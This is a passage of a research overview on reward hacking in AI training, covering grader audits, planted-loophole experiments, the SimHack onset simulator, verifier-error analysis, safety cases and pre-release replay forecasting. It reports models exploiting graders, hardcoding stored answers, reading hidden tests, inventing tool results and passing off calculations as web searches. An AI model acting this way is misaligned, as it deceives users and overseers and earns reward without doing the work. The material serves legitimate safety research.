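Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits, but almost none against an attacker that could read the code. The repairs helped against both and only slightly reduced the success rate of honest solutions. When the researchers removed all the checks on honest work, the success rate of the attacker that could read the code fell further, to 57.5 per cent, but honest success dropped to 71.2 per cent.

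Searching again after each repair also mattered. A single repair, made after collecting up to 15 successful attacks and using the same kind of checks, left the rate at 83.3 per cent when Opus could read the code. In one task, each repair to the loop's grader exposed another way to tamper with the comparison of results, and the single repair did not fix those later weaknesses.

Zeng and colleagues also returned to KernelBench, using 53 tasks. Opus 5 never beat the hardened grader without seeing its code, with or without hints. When it could see the code, it succeeded in 81.1 per cent of attempts. The zeros in both studies therefore apply to an attacker that cannot see the grader's code, and don't show that the grader has no loopholes left.

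### Checking exploits against a correct fix

Both studies used a model to decide whether a passing run was an exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead ran each suspicious patch alongside the project's own correct fix. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software.

The attacker proposed up to three wrong patches per task. If a patch passed the tests, a program first compared its text with the correct fix, ignoring differences such as spacing. For patches that didn't match, a model wrote a probe, a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The probe ran once on the suspicious patch and twice on the correct fix, so that Rajan could discard inputs where the correct fix gave unstable results. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the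 correct fix on any remaining input.

In the postage example, a probe with a £60 order would expose the patch with the £70 threshold, and one with a £30 order would expose the patch that recognises only £20. Probes with only £10 and £90 orders would not expose the wrong threshold.

The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. The text comparison removed three of these as false alarms because the only passing patches were the correct fix, leaving 11 hackable tasks.

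| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the correct fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the correct fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Both attackers in the first two rows saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix, with a warning not to copy it, so the rise from 22.4 to 57.8 per cent fairly compares a weaker model with a stronger one. (The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs.) An agent in training doesn't see the fix, so the 32.0 per cent measured without the excerpt is probably more relevant to training. Without the excerpt, 31 per cent of Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" were actually the correct fix, compared with 4 per cent when it saw the excerpt.

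The final column matters because a different patch is not always wrong. Two programmers can fix the same fault but handle an unrelated case differently, and neither patch is a mistake if the issue doesn't mention that case. But 6 to 12 inputs can easily miss a real error. A person who read the first attacker's passing patches found clear exploits on eight of the 49 tasks (16.3 per cent), which lies between the two figures in the first row. All the tasks came from two software projects, so these rates don't describe coding tasks in general.

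Rajan also tried a less demanding check: whether models do unusually well on tasks with loopholes. Across 134 public submissions, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. At least part of this gap arises because an attacker can hack only tasks whose tests it can pass, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. After Rajan allowed for this, the evidence that the loopholes had any effect was modest.

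### Repairs that reject the correct answer

A repair test should accept the correct fix and reject the exploit. The postage example shows how each half can go wrong.

| New test | Correct fix | Charges only at £20 | Threshold at £70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £30 order pays £3 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A £60 order pays nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A £60 order pays £3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
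| A £90 order pays nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first two tests each block one wrong patch. The third would deny reward to every correct solution, and the fourth adds nothing.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write repair tests for the SWE-bench tasks and ran them on the correct fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected a correct fix. Their errors included checking for code in the wrong place and requiring the opposite of the documented behaviour. If developers had added these tests to the grader unchecked, it would have given those correct fixes no reward.

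A model judge also reviewed the tests, and 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked its exploit could be checked by execution. Only 31 were correct. Of the other 30 tests, 14 rejected the correct fix and 16 accepted both the correct fix and the exploit. Discarding tests that reject the correct fix eliminates the first type of error, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases among the tests that remained. In the run without that step, the judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one of those repairs.

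Rajan had relied on the judge too, and the first version of the paper reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired. Running the tests later exposed this error and two silent faults in Rajan's own software. One fault had directed most of the repairs in three of the four runs at the wrong exploits. Another program had skipped the parts of a patch that did not fit and tested the rest without reporting the omission.

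Graders can reject correct work even when nobody has hardened them. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the graders for at least 59.4 per cent of them rejected correct solutions. Developers who look only for exploits will therefore miss this kind of error.

### Wrong fixes in training data

A loophole in a grader does the most damage after it has shaped what a model learns. SWE-smith, a public training set, contains 5,016 runs that researchers used to train a coding agent. They kept each run because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes, and 19.4 per cent of them gave a different result on a case that the issue described.

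A model then reviewed the differences and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9 per cent) to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in the order of their results. Two further model reviews gave a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. The same procedure gave 5.4 per cent for R2E-Gym, a second public training set.

Some of the wrong fixes looked deliberate. One recognised the tests by their random numbers and returned stored answers. Another left a login service without two of its security checks, though that may have been carelessness.

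No person labelled any of these cases, and models from one company wrote the probes and did all the reviewing, so they could share mistakes. The official fix is also an imperfect standard, since the agent's patch followed the issue more closely in 15 of the harmless cases.

A later search brought the total number of wrong fixes found in SWE-smith to 324. For 290 of them, Rajan produced a new test that, when run, accepted the correct fix and rejected the wrong one. Models can evidently write good repair tests, but someone needs to run each test before relying on it.

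### Corrupting correct answers

Scientific tasks often ask for a table, a map or a measured value, and the grader allows some error. Attackers may overlook faults in these error tolerances. Rajan tested for such faults by taking the correct outputs from 40 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and damaging them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise or removing values. This produced 780 wrong answers without using a language model, and Rajan ran each one through the real grader.

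Five of the 40 graders accepted a clearly wrong answer. One checked only the number of rows in each table and its smallest value, so it gave full reward even when the locations the task asked for were missing. Rajan's single-attempt attacks had hacked none of these five tasks. A more persistent agent, given an hour per task and told to try at least three kinds of attack, had also earned no reward on the four it finished.

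Attackers look for a way to get reward without doing the work, while corruption tests measure how much error the grader tolerates. An agent could discover that tolerance by accident and learn to do careless work. Fixing it may require an expert. One grader accepted a magnetic map with every value 34 per cent too high, and Rajan left the grader unchanged because specialists would have to decide how much error the method should allow.

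### Planting loopholes to see who uses them

These audits show whether a model can exploit a grader when told to, but an agent working normally may never try. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested for exploitation during normal work by planting loopholes and automatically recording whether models used them.

For each planted loophole, a function $h(o,a)$ equals 1 if the agent exploits it by taking action $a$ after observing $o$, and 0 otherwise. A run counts as a hack if $h$ equals 1 at any step, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour. The hack rate is the share of runs that count as hacks.

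The environments were text games in which models could look through a set of files. One file might contain the solution to a puzzle, and another the game's code with a deliberate error. Twelve models used a planted loophole in 17 per cent of runs on average, and most models did so more often when the puzzles were harder. In runs of ten consecutive word games, a model that had opened the solution once almost always did so again, though by then it knew where to find it.

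In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method to 89 command-line and coding tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, then ran five models with five levels of warning.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid loopholes | Told that information may have leaked | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
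|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues point out that the second column is the most realistic, because developers can tell a model not to cheat but can't name a loophole they haven't found. This warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but the rate rose for Gemini.

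The figures without a warning are harder to interpret. The folder's notice explained what the files were for but, as printed in the paper, did not forbid opening them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The run still counts as a hack, although many users would consider this behavior acceptable.

The method also detects only the loopholes that the designers planted, so the true rates could be higher. A low rate for one kind of loophole is also weak evidence about the rates for others. Four of the same models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks in a benchmark where the tests contradicted the instructions, but on at most 2 per cent in EvilGenie.

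### Does a failed attack mean the grader is safe?

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was too weak. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5 more than doubled the share of tasks found to be hackable, though the tests hadn't changed. Tasks can also remain hackable after experts repair a benchmark. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker then hacked 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark, given one attempt without the tests and one with them.

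If an exploit works once in a hundred tries, 49 independent attempts, the number in the KernelBench evaluation, will miss it 61 per cent of the time. A training run with 100,000 attempts at tasks that share the grader would reward it about 1,000 times at that rate, and each reward would make it more common. Zhong and colleagues' evaluation could not show this effect because they collected the attacks once and rescored the same programs on every version of the grader, so the attackers never learned which attempts had worked.

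An agent in training learns from its scores, so it falls somewhere between an attacker that sees nothing and one that reads the grader's code. When Opus 5 attacked Zeng and colleagues' Terminal Bench graders, the figures for those two extremes were 12.1 and 63.1 per cent. It seems prudent to plan for a figure well above 12.1 per cent. Agents may also look for another route when developers close the first. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions agents that tried other commands after the Qwen team blocked some actions on GitHub.

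But a hackable grader does not always produce a model that hacks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, small open models trained on coding tasks with loopholes learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for them. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, 9 of the 112 tasks were hackable, but Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong. Both results are encouraging, but the first may reflect weak models, and the second comes from models that were being tested with those graders, not trained on them.

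Large developers also have to keep up with the number of new tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of that year, the company was producing training environments so quickly that exploits and faulty set-ups "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploits to broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repairing them.

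The new process still let some faults through. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed an automatic warning as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. For coding tasks, running the suspected exploit alongside a known correct solution would often show whether the warning was correct. Rajan's checks of the SWE-bench patches cost less than $15 in model fees.

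## Forecasting when reward hacking will take over a training run

Auditing a grader rarely removes every loophole, so developers may start training with some still open. The damage then depends on how soon the model begins to exploit them and how quickly training reinforces the habit. *SimHack*, a training simulator built by researchers at Google and the University of Illinois, is meant to predict this before a full run starts. It uses little compute, so developers can first compare several ways of training a model.

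### Why the starting rate is not enough

At each training step, the model makes several attempts at each of a few problems, the grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If $H_t$ is the share of attempts at step $t$ that are hacks, the onset of reward hacking is the first step at which hacks make up at least half:

$$t_{50}=\min\{t: H_t\ge 0.5\}.$$

One might expect a model that hacks more at the start to reach onset sooner. An invented calculation shows why it may not. Suppose the odds of hacking, meaning the number of hacks for every other attempt, grow by a fraction $g$ at each step. Starting from a hacking rate of $h$, the number of steps to reach half is

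$$\frac{\ln\big((1-h)/h\big)}{\ln(1+g)}.$$

A model that starts out reward hacking 1 per cent of the time, with the odds growing by 10 per cent a step, takes about 48 steps to reach 50 per cent. A model that starts at 5 per cent takes longer, about 60 steps, if its odds grow by only 5 per cent a step.

In the real runs behind *SimHack*, some models hacked more than others at the start but took longer to reach onset. The same starting model reached onset at very different steps when the researchers changed the recipe: the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. Even repeated runs of one recipe differed, because the attempts are partly random. The simulator therefore predicts a range of onset steps for each recipe.

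Hacking can grow quickly when honest success is rare. The researchers trained with GRPO, a method that reinforces an attempt according to how much better it scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. If $k$ of $K$ attempts pass and the rest fail, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the push towards each passing attempt as

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

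With 16 attempts, a hack that is the only pass gets a push of 3.75, while a hack that passes alongside eight correct answers gets 0.85. This may explain why putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. That order groups the hard problems late in the run, when few correct answers pass alongside the hacks.

Onset also tended to come earlier with more attempts per problem. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a batch of 16 has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2 per cent chance.

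### How the simulator works

For every problem, *SimHack* stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. The starting values come from sampling the model before training. At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the recipe would use and draws random outcomes from their probabilities. It then updates the probabilities for all problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can encourage hacks on others.

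Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which training has changed the logarithm of the odds of hacking, compared with "anything else", on one problem. A separate $\Delta_t$ does the same for correct answers. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, each update is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\Delta_t+\eta b_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the outcomes just drawn. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, and $b_t$ adds new ones.

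Suppose the model starts with 20 per cent correct answers, 1 per cent hacks and 79 per cent other attempts on a problem. After a while, $\Delta$ is 1 for correct answers, 4 for hacks and 0 for other attempts. The relative weights are then $20e\approx 54$, $e^4\approx 55$ and 79, so correct answers and hacks each make up about 29 per cent.

The simulator has to learn how strongly an outcome on one problem affects the others. It does so from reference runs, which are real training runs, usually of a smaller model. A program adjusts the simulator until it gives high probability to the behaviour at each step of those runs. The researchers then simulate a new recipe 100 times and record when hacking takes over each time.

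The fitted values also show which problems are most likely to spread hacking. The top-ranked problem was one where the model's code returned stored answers for three inputs and zero for everything else. When the researchers let models pass by satisfying only the examples in the question, such stored answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to fit the examples, but they came to dominate training. A developer who only counted suspicious answers before training might therefore have reviewed the wrong problems.

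### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes and two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All the tasks were programming problems from LeetCode. In 305 runs, the model could write its own test function, which the grader ran. In the other 20, it could pass by storing the answers to the examples.

For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model under one recipe, then predicted how runs of the larger model would turn out under eight recipes. For each of the eight, they repeatedly split ten real runs of the larger model in half and compared *SimHack*'s forecast of one half with a forecast based on the other half.

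| | *SimHack* | Five real runs of the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onset | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty score for predicting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

Five real runs can predict onset less accurately than a simulation because onset varies so much between runs that five is a small sample. One recipe had no error under either method, probably because none of its runs reached onset; for such runs, the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, *SimHack* would still have a much lower average error, at 12.9 per cent compared with 26.9 per cent for the real runs.

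The last row of the table matters most to a cautious developer. It scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. *SimHack* is better at ranking recipes than at setting a safe stopping point, and on this measure it did better than the real runs on four recipes and worse on three.

The researchers used that ranking to choose an order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four that looked best in the simulator, and trained real models on them. Reward hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders. The comparison did not include the hand-made orders that the simulator had rejected, so it does not show how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection and how much from the designs.

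The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of processor time. Trying three recipes on the larger model would take longer, since its runs averaged 49 hours each. The researchers also sampled 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems to estimate the starting probabilities. That is about a million attempts, more than ten times as many as in an average training run of the larger model, though generating attempts takes less compute than training on them.

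### What the forecast depends on

*SimHack* forecasts only hacks that a detector already recognises. The researchers could label each attempt at these coding tasks because they had full sets of tests and known solutions. If the labels missed an exploit, the simulator would treat it as an honest answer or an ordinary failure.

The new recipes must also draw on the same pool of problems as the reference runs, and nobody has yet shown that the method works outside programming. The larger model was less than seven times the size of the smaller one. Small reference runs would give little warning of an exploit that only a much more capable model can find, such as the one that stopped cars on the ramp.

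Very rare hacks also make forecasting difficult. If none of 1,024 attempts at a problem is a hack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. The simulator fills in a small positive rate, and the choice of rate can affect the forecast. If the odds of a hack grow by 10 per cent a step, hacks make up half of attempts after 61 steps from a starting rate of 0.3 per cent, but after 121 steps from 0.001 per cent.

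### Warning signs during the run

Once training starts, developers can also look for warning signs in the model itself. Beigi and colleagues asked their model questions about exploits, and its scores gave about 40 steps' warning of regular hacking. The length of that warning depends on the score used as a threshold. They chose theirs to describe their own runs, so a developer with a different model would need to find a suitable value.

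More persuasive evidence comes from comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) that all hacked less than 5 per cent of the time. Twenty steps later, those with low scores on the questions hacked 5 per cent of the time, while those with high scores hacked 37 per cent of the time.

Asking the model directly also revealed more than reading its reasoning. In about a third of the cases where it could explain an exploit when asked, the exploit did not appear in the reasoning it wrote while solving the task. The network's internal activity is another possible signal. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of a hack often appear there before the model finishes its answer, although it tested this on only one benchmark.

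### Why reward can rise while correctness falls

Watching the reward itself is not enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed training with a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and $q$ the share of those that are hacks. Correct answers then make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. Reward rises while correctness falls when

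$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p>0,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60 to 70 per cent while hacks grow from 20 to 40 per cent of accepted answers, correctness falls from 48 to 42 per cent.

They also derived what makes hacks gain on correct answers. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at the rate

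$$p(1-p)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, because hacks contribute more to the update as they become more common. If the first term were −0.2 and the squared length 1, hacks' share of accepted answers would fall when it was below 20 per cent and rise when it was above. In practice the directions change during training, so this threshold is not fixed.

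The condition is hard to use as a warning because developers usually don't know $q$. Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, work it out even from a complete record of the prompts, answers and grades. In the postage example, a patch with the wrong £70 threshold passes both tests, so the grader records the same pass as it would for a correct patch. A person who reads the patch might notice the mistake, but only by using information the grader doesn't have.

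One test of the analysis used a small language model trained to replace digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint that was mostly wrong but ended in the correct two digits. By the end of training, the grader accepted 99.4 per cent of answers to new questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

The researchers then audited some of the accepted answers to check whether they were really correct, and changed the training updates to discourage the hacks they found. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer during training and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them. The conditions were favourable because the audits were always right and the researchers had taught the model this hack beforehand.

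### Does delaying onset solve the problem?

Delaying onset helps if the run ends first. If reordering the problems moved onset from step 120 to step 236, a 200-step run would finish before hacks made up half of attempts. But half is a high threshold, because a developer who stopped just before onset would have a model that hacks nearly half the time. In the invented example that starts at 1 per cent, hacks reach 10 per cent of attempts at about step 25 and half at step 48. The same definition works with a lower threshold, which would be more sensible for a model that people will use.

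Delaying hacking is also useful only to the extent that the model learns during the extra time. With the four orders chosen for *SimHack*, hacking began almost twice as late, but the rate of correct answers without hacking, measured before it began, was only 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

A model that has learned to hack may keep the ability after it stops. Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked about 40 per cent of the time and switched it to a correct reward. Hacking fell to 3 per cent, but the model's score on questions about exploits hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of that speed may have come from the model getting better at the tasks in general. Even so, a developer who fixes a grader halfway through a run should not assume that the model is safe to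 train on another flawed grader.

Li and colleagues tried to reverse hacking during training. They started from models that were already hacking in about a quarter of their attempts, and applied a stricter check to some of the attempts that passed the ordinary grader. Because a hack is reinforced most strongly when few other attempts at the same problem pass, they checked the problems with the fewest passes first.

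They also punished each hack they caught. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5, and a caught hack −2.5. If every pass on a problem were a hack, lowering the hacks to 0.5 would give all the attempts the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them. At −2.5, the hacks score 3 points below the failures instead of 3 points above, so training discourages them exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged them.

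When the budget allowed auditing a third of passing attempts, hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing problems in random order, with the same penalty and the same budget rule, left hacking between 36 and 52 per cent. The method still needs a reliable stricter check, and an exploit that fools both checks would go unpunished.

Li and colleagues also added up the pushes towards and away from hacks at the start of a run, after allowing for the audits. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether the audits would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs. Its size was less informative, because one audit rule improved the total but led to worse results in training.

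### Safety cases for training runs

In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to gather evidence from smaller ones. The delay followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and the safeguards. These smaller runs had a similar purpose to *SimHack*'s reference runs, though OpenAI was assessing much more than reward hacking.

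On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to reach with AI models.

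The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several proposed measures. Developers would adjust graders to penalise exploits, and have people and AI agents review training data. They would also track how often models recognise they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, because a model penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

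*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that the proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would need to trace where else they had used a misaligned model, such as to generate data or grade other models.

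A forecast like *SimHack*'s could support a narrow claim in a safety case, for example, that a known loophole is unlikely to dominate before a given training step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Apollo will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. If Moya and colleagues are right, the rewards in those records will not be enough to establish whether the claim is true, and Apollo will need to judge for itself what the models did.

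## Replaying past conversations through a model before release

Developers can check what a trained model has learned before releasing it. One way is to take conversations that people had with the previous model, have the new model answer the same messages, and look for bad behaviour in its answers. OpenAI calls its version of this test Deployment Simulation. The test avoids part of a long-standing problem in judging a new policy from the records of an old one.

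### What old records leave out

A hospital's records show what happened to each patient after the treatment the doctors chose, but not what would have happened after a different treatment. Off-policy evaluation tries to judge a new policy from such records.

A common method is importance weighting, the same correction that testers apply to a biased search for rare failures. Here the weight of each recorded run $i$ compares the two policies:

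$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of each run's return multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a treatment involves three decisions between drug A and drug B. Doctors chose A with probability 0.1 each time, and the new policy chooses it with probability 0.9. A patient who got A all three times has weight (0.9/0.1)³ = 729.

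| Times the patient got drug A | Expected patients out of 1,000 | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
| 1 | 243 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 729 | 0.0014 | 0.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the estimate depends on one patient. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is about 1.9, so a thousand records give about as much information as two patients treated under the new policy. There is also a 37 per cent chance that none of the thousand patients got A three times, in which case the estimate would leave out the new policy's most common course of treatment. If the doctors had never chosen A, the formula would divide by zero, and we couldn't learn what A does from any number of records.

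The problem is worse when the new policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, because a single disagreement reduces a record's weight to zero. As *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains, the method then in effect keeps only the patients whose treatment matched the new policy at every decision. If doctors agree with the policy on a random half of decisions, about one patient in 1,024 matches after ten decisions.

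Real medical records can be just as uninformative. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 500 patients. For one learned policy, a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500, so the effective sample size was 1.

### How a dangerous treatment can score well

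Missing records can also make a bad policy look good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a sepsis policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so these patients' records get weights close to zero. Those records contain most of the deaths, which then disappear from the estimate.

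The paper argues this from the formula without measuring it, but a made-up example shows the effect. Suppose doctors gave no drugs to 80 mildly ill patients, who all survived, and treated 20 critical patients, of whom 12 died. Survival scores 1 and death scores −1, so the doctors average (88 − 12) / 100 = 0.76. A policy that treats nobody matches the doctors' decisions in all 80 mild cases and none of the critical ones, so its estimated score is 80 / 100 = 0.80. A common variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, which gives a score of 1. If all 20 critical patients would have died without treatment, the policy's true average is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.60.

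The developers of AI Clinician, a system that learned to recommend sepsis treatments from hospital records, defended their evaluation against critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They said there was no sign that the evaluation favoured the least sick patients, but acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem".

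Researchers can instead fit a model that predicts the results of each treatment, or combine such a model with importance weights. There is little data for fitting the model to treatments that doctors rarely chose, and *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the combined methods still depend on the effective sample size.

### Answering old messages with a new model

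Chatbot developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having the new model write its answer and then reading it, instead of looking for a record in which the old model happened to write what the new one would. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Developers first choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they delete everything after it, including the old model's answer. The new model then writes the next answer.

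An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. A language model then checks every answer for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The forecast of how often model $X$ will show misbehaviour $c$ after release is $r_c(X\to Y)$, the share of its answers that show $c$ when it answers conversations from model $Y$. Once $X$ is in use, the researchers run the same checks on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

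The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may be less accurate for those uses.

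### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving forbidden content and nine involving conduct such as deceiving the user. They registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results for 12 to 26 March.

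The table gives some of the results per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
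| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that the rate for tool results would triple was within 5 per cent of the real figure, but the forecast for fake searches was 21 times too low.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used this set to test models before release, and it covers nine kinds of forbidden content. To forecast whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared the new model's result on each test with the old model's. Across three releases, a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent).

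That gap somewhat overstates replay's advantage. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where neither model gave an unsafe answer in the tests. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine forecasts after the models involved had been released.

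Forecasting exact rates was harder. The baseline forecast assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer than this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better, so the main hypothesis that the team had registered failed. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, though nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

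To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Because the users and the model were the same, any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live product, and it has since fixed that software.

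### Calculator hacking

The fake searches first appeared in GPT-5.1. When a question involved arithmetic, the model would sometimes use its web browser tool as a calculator, then behave as though it had searched the web. A user who saw the apparent search might wrongly assume that the answer came from an outside source. Williams and colleagues named this calculator hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period.

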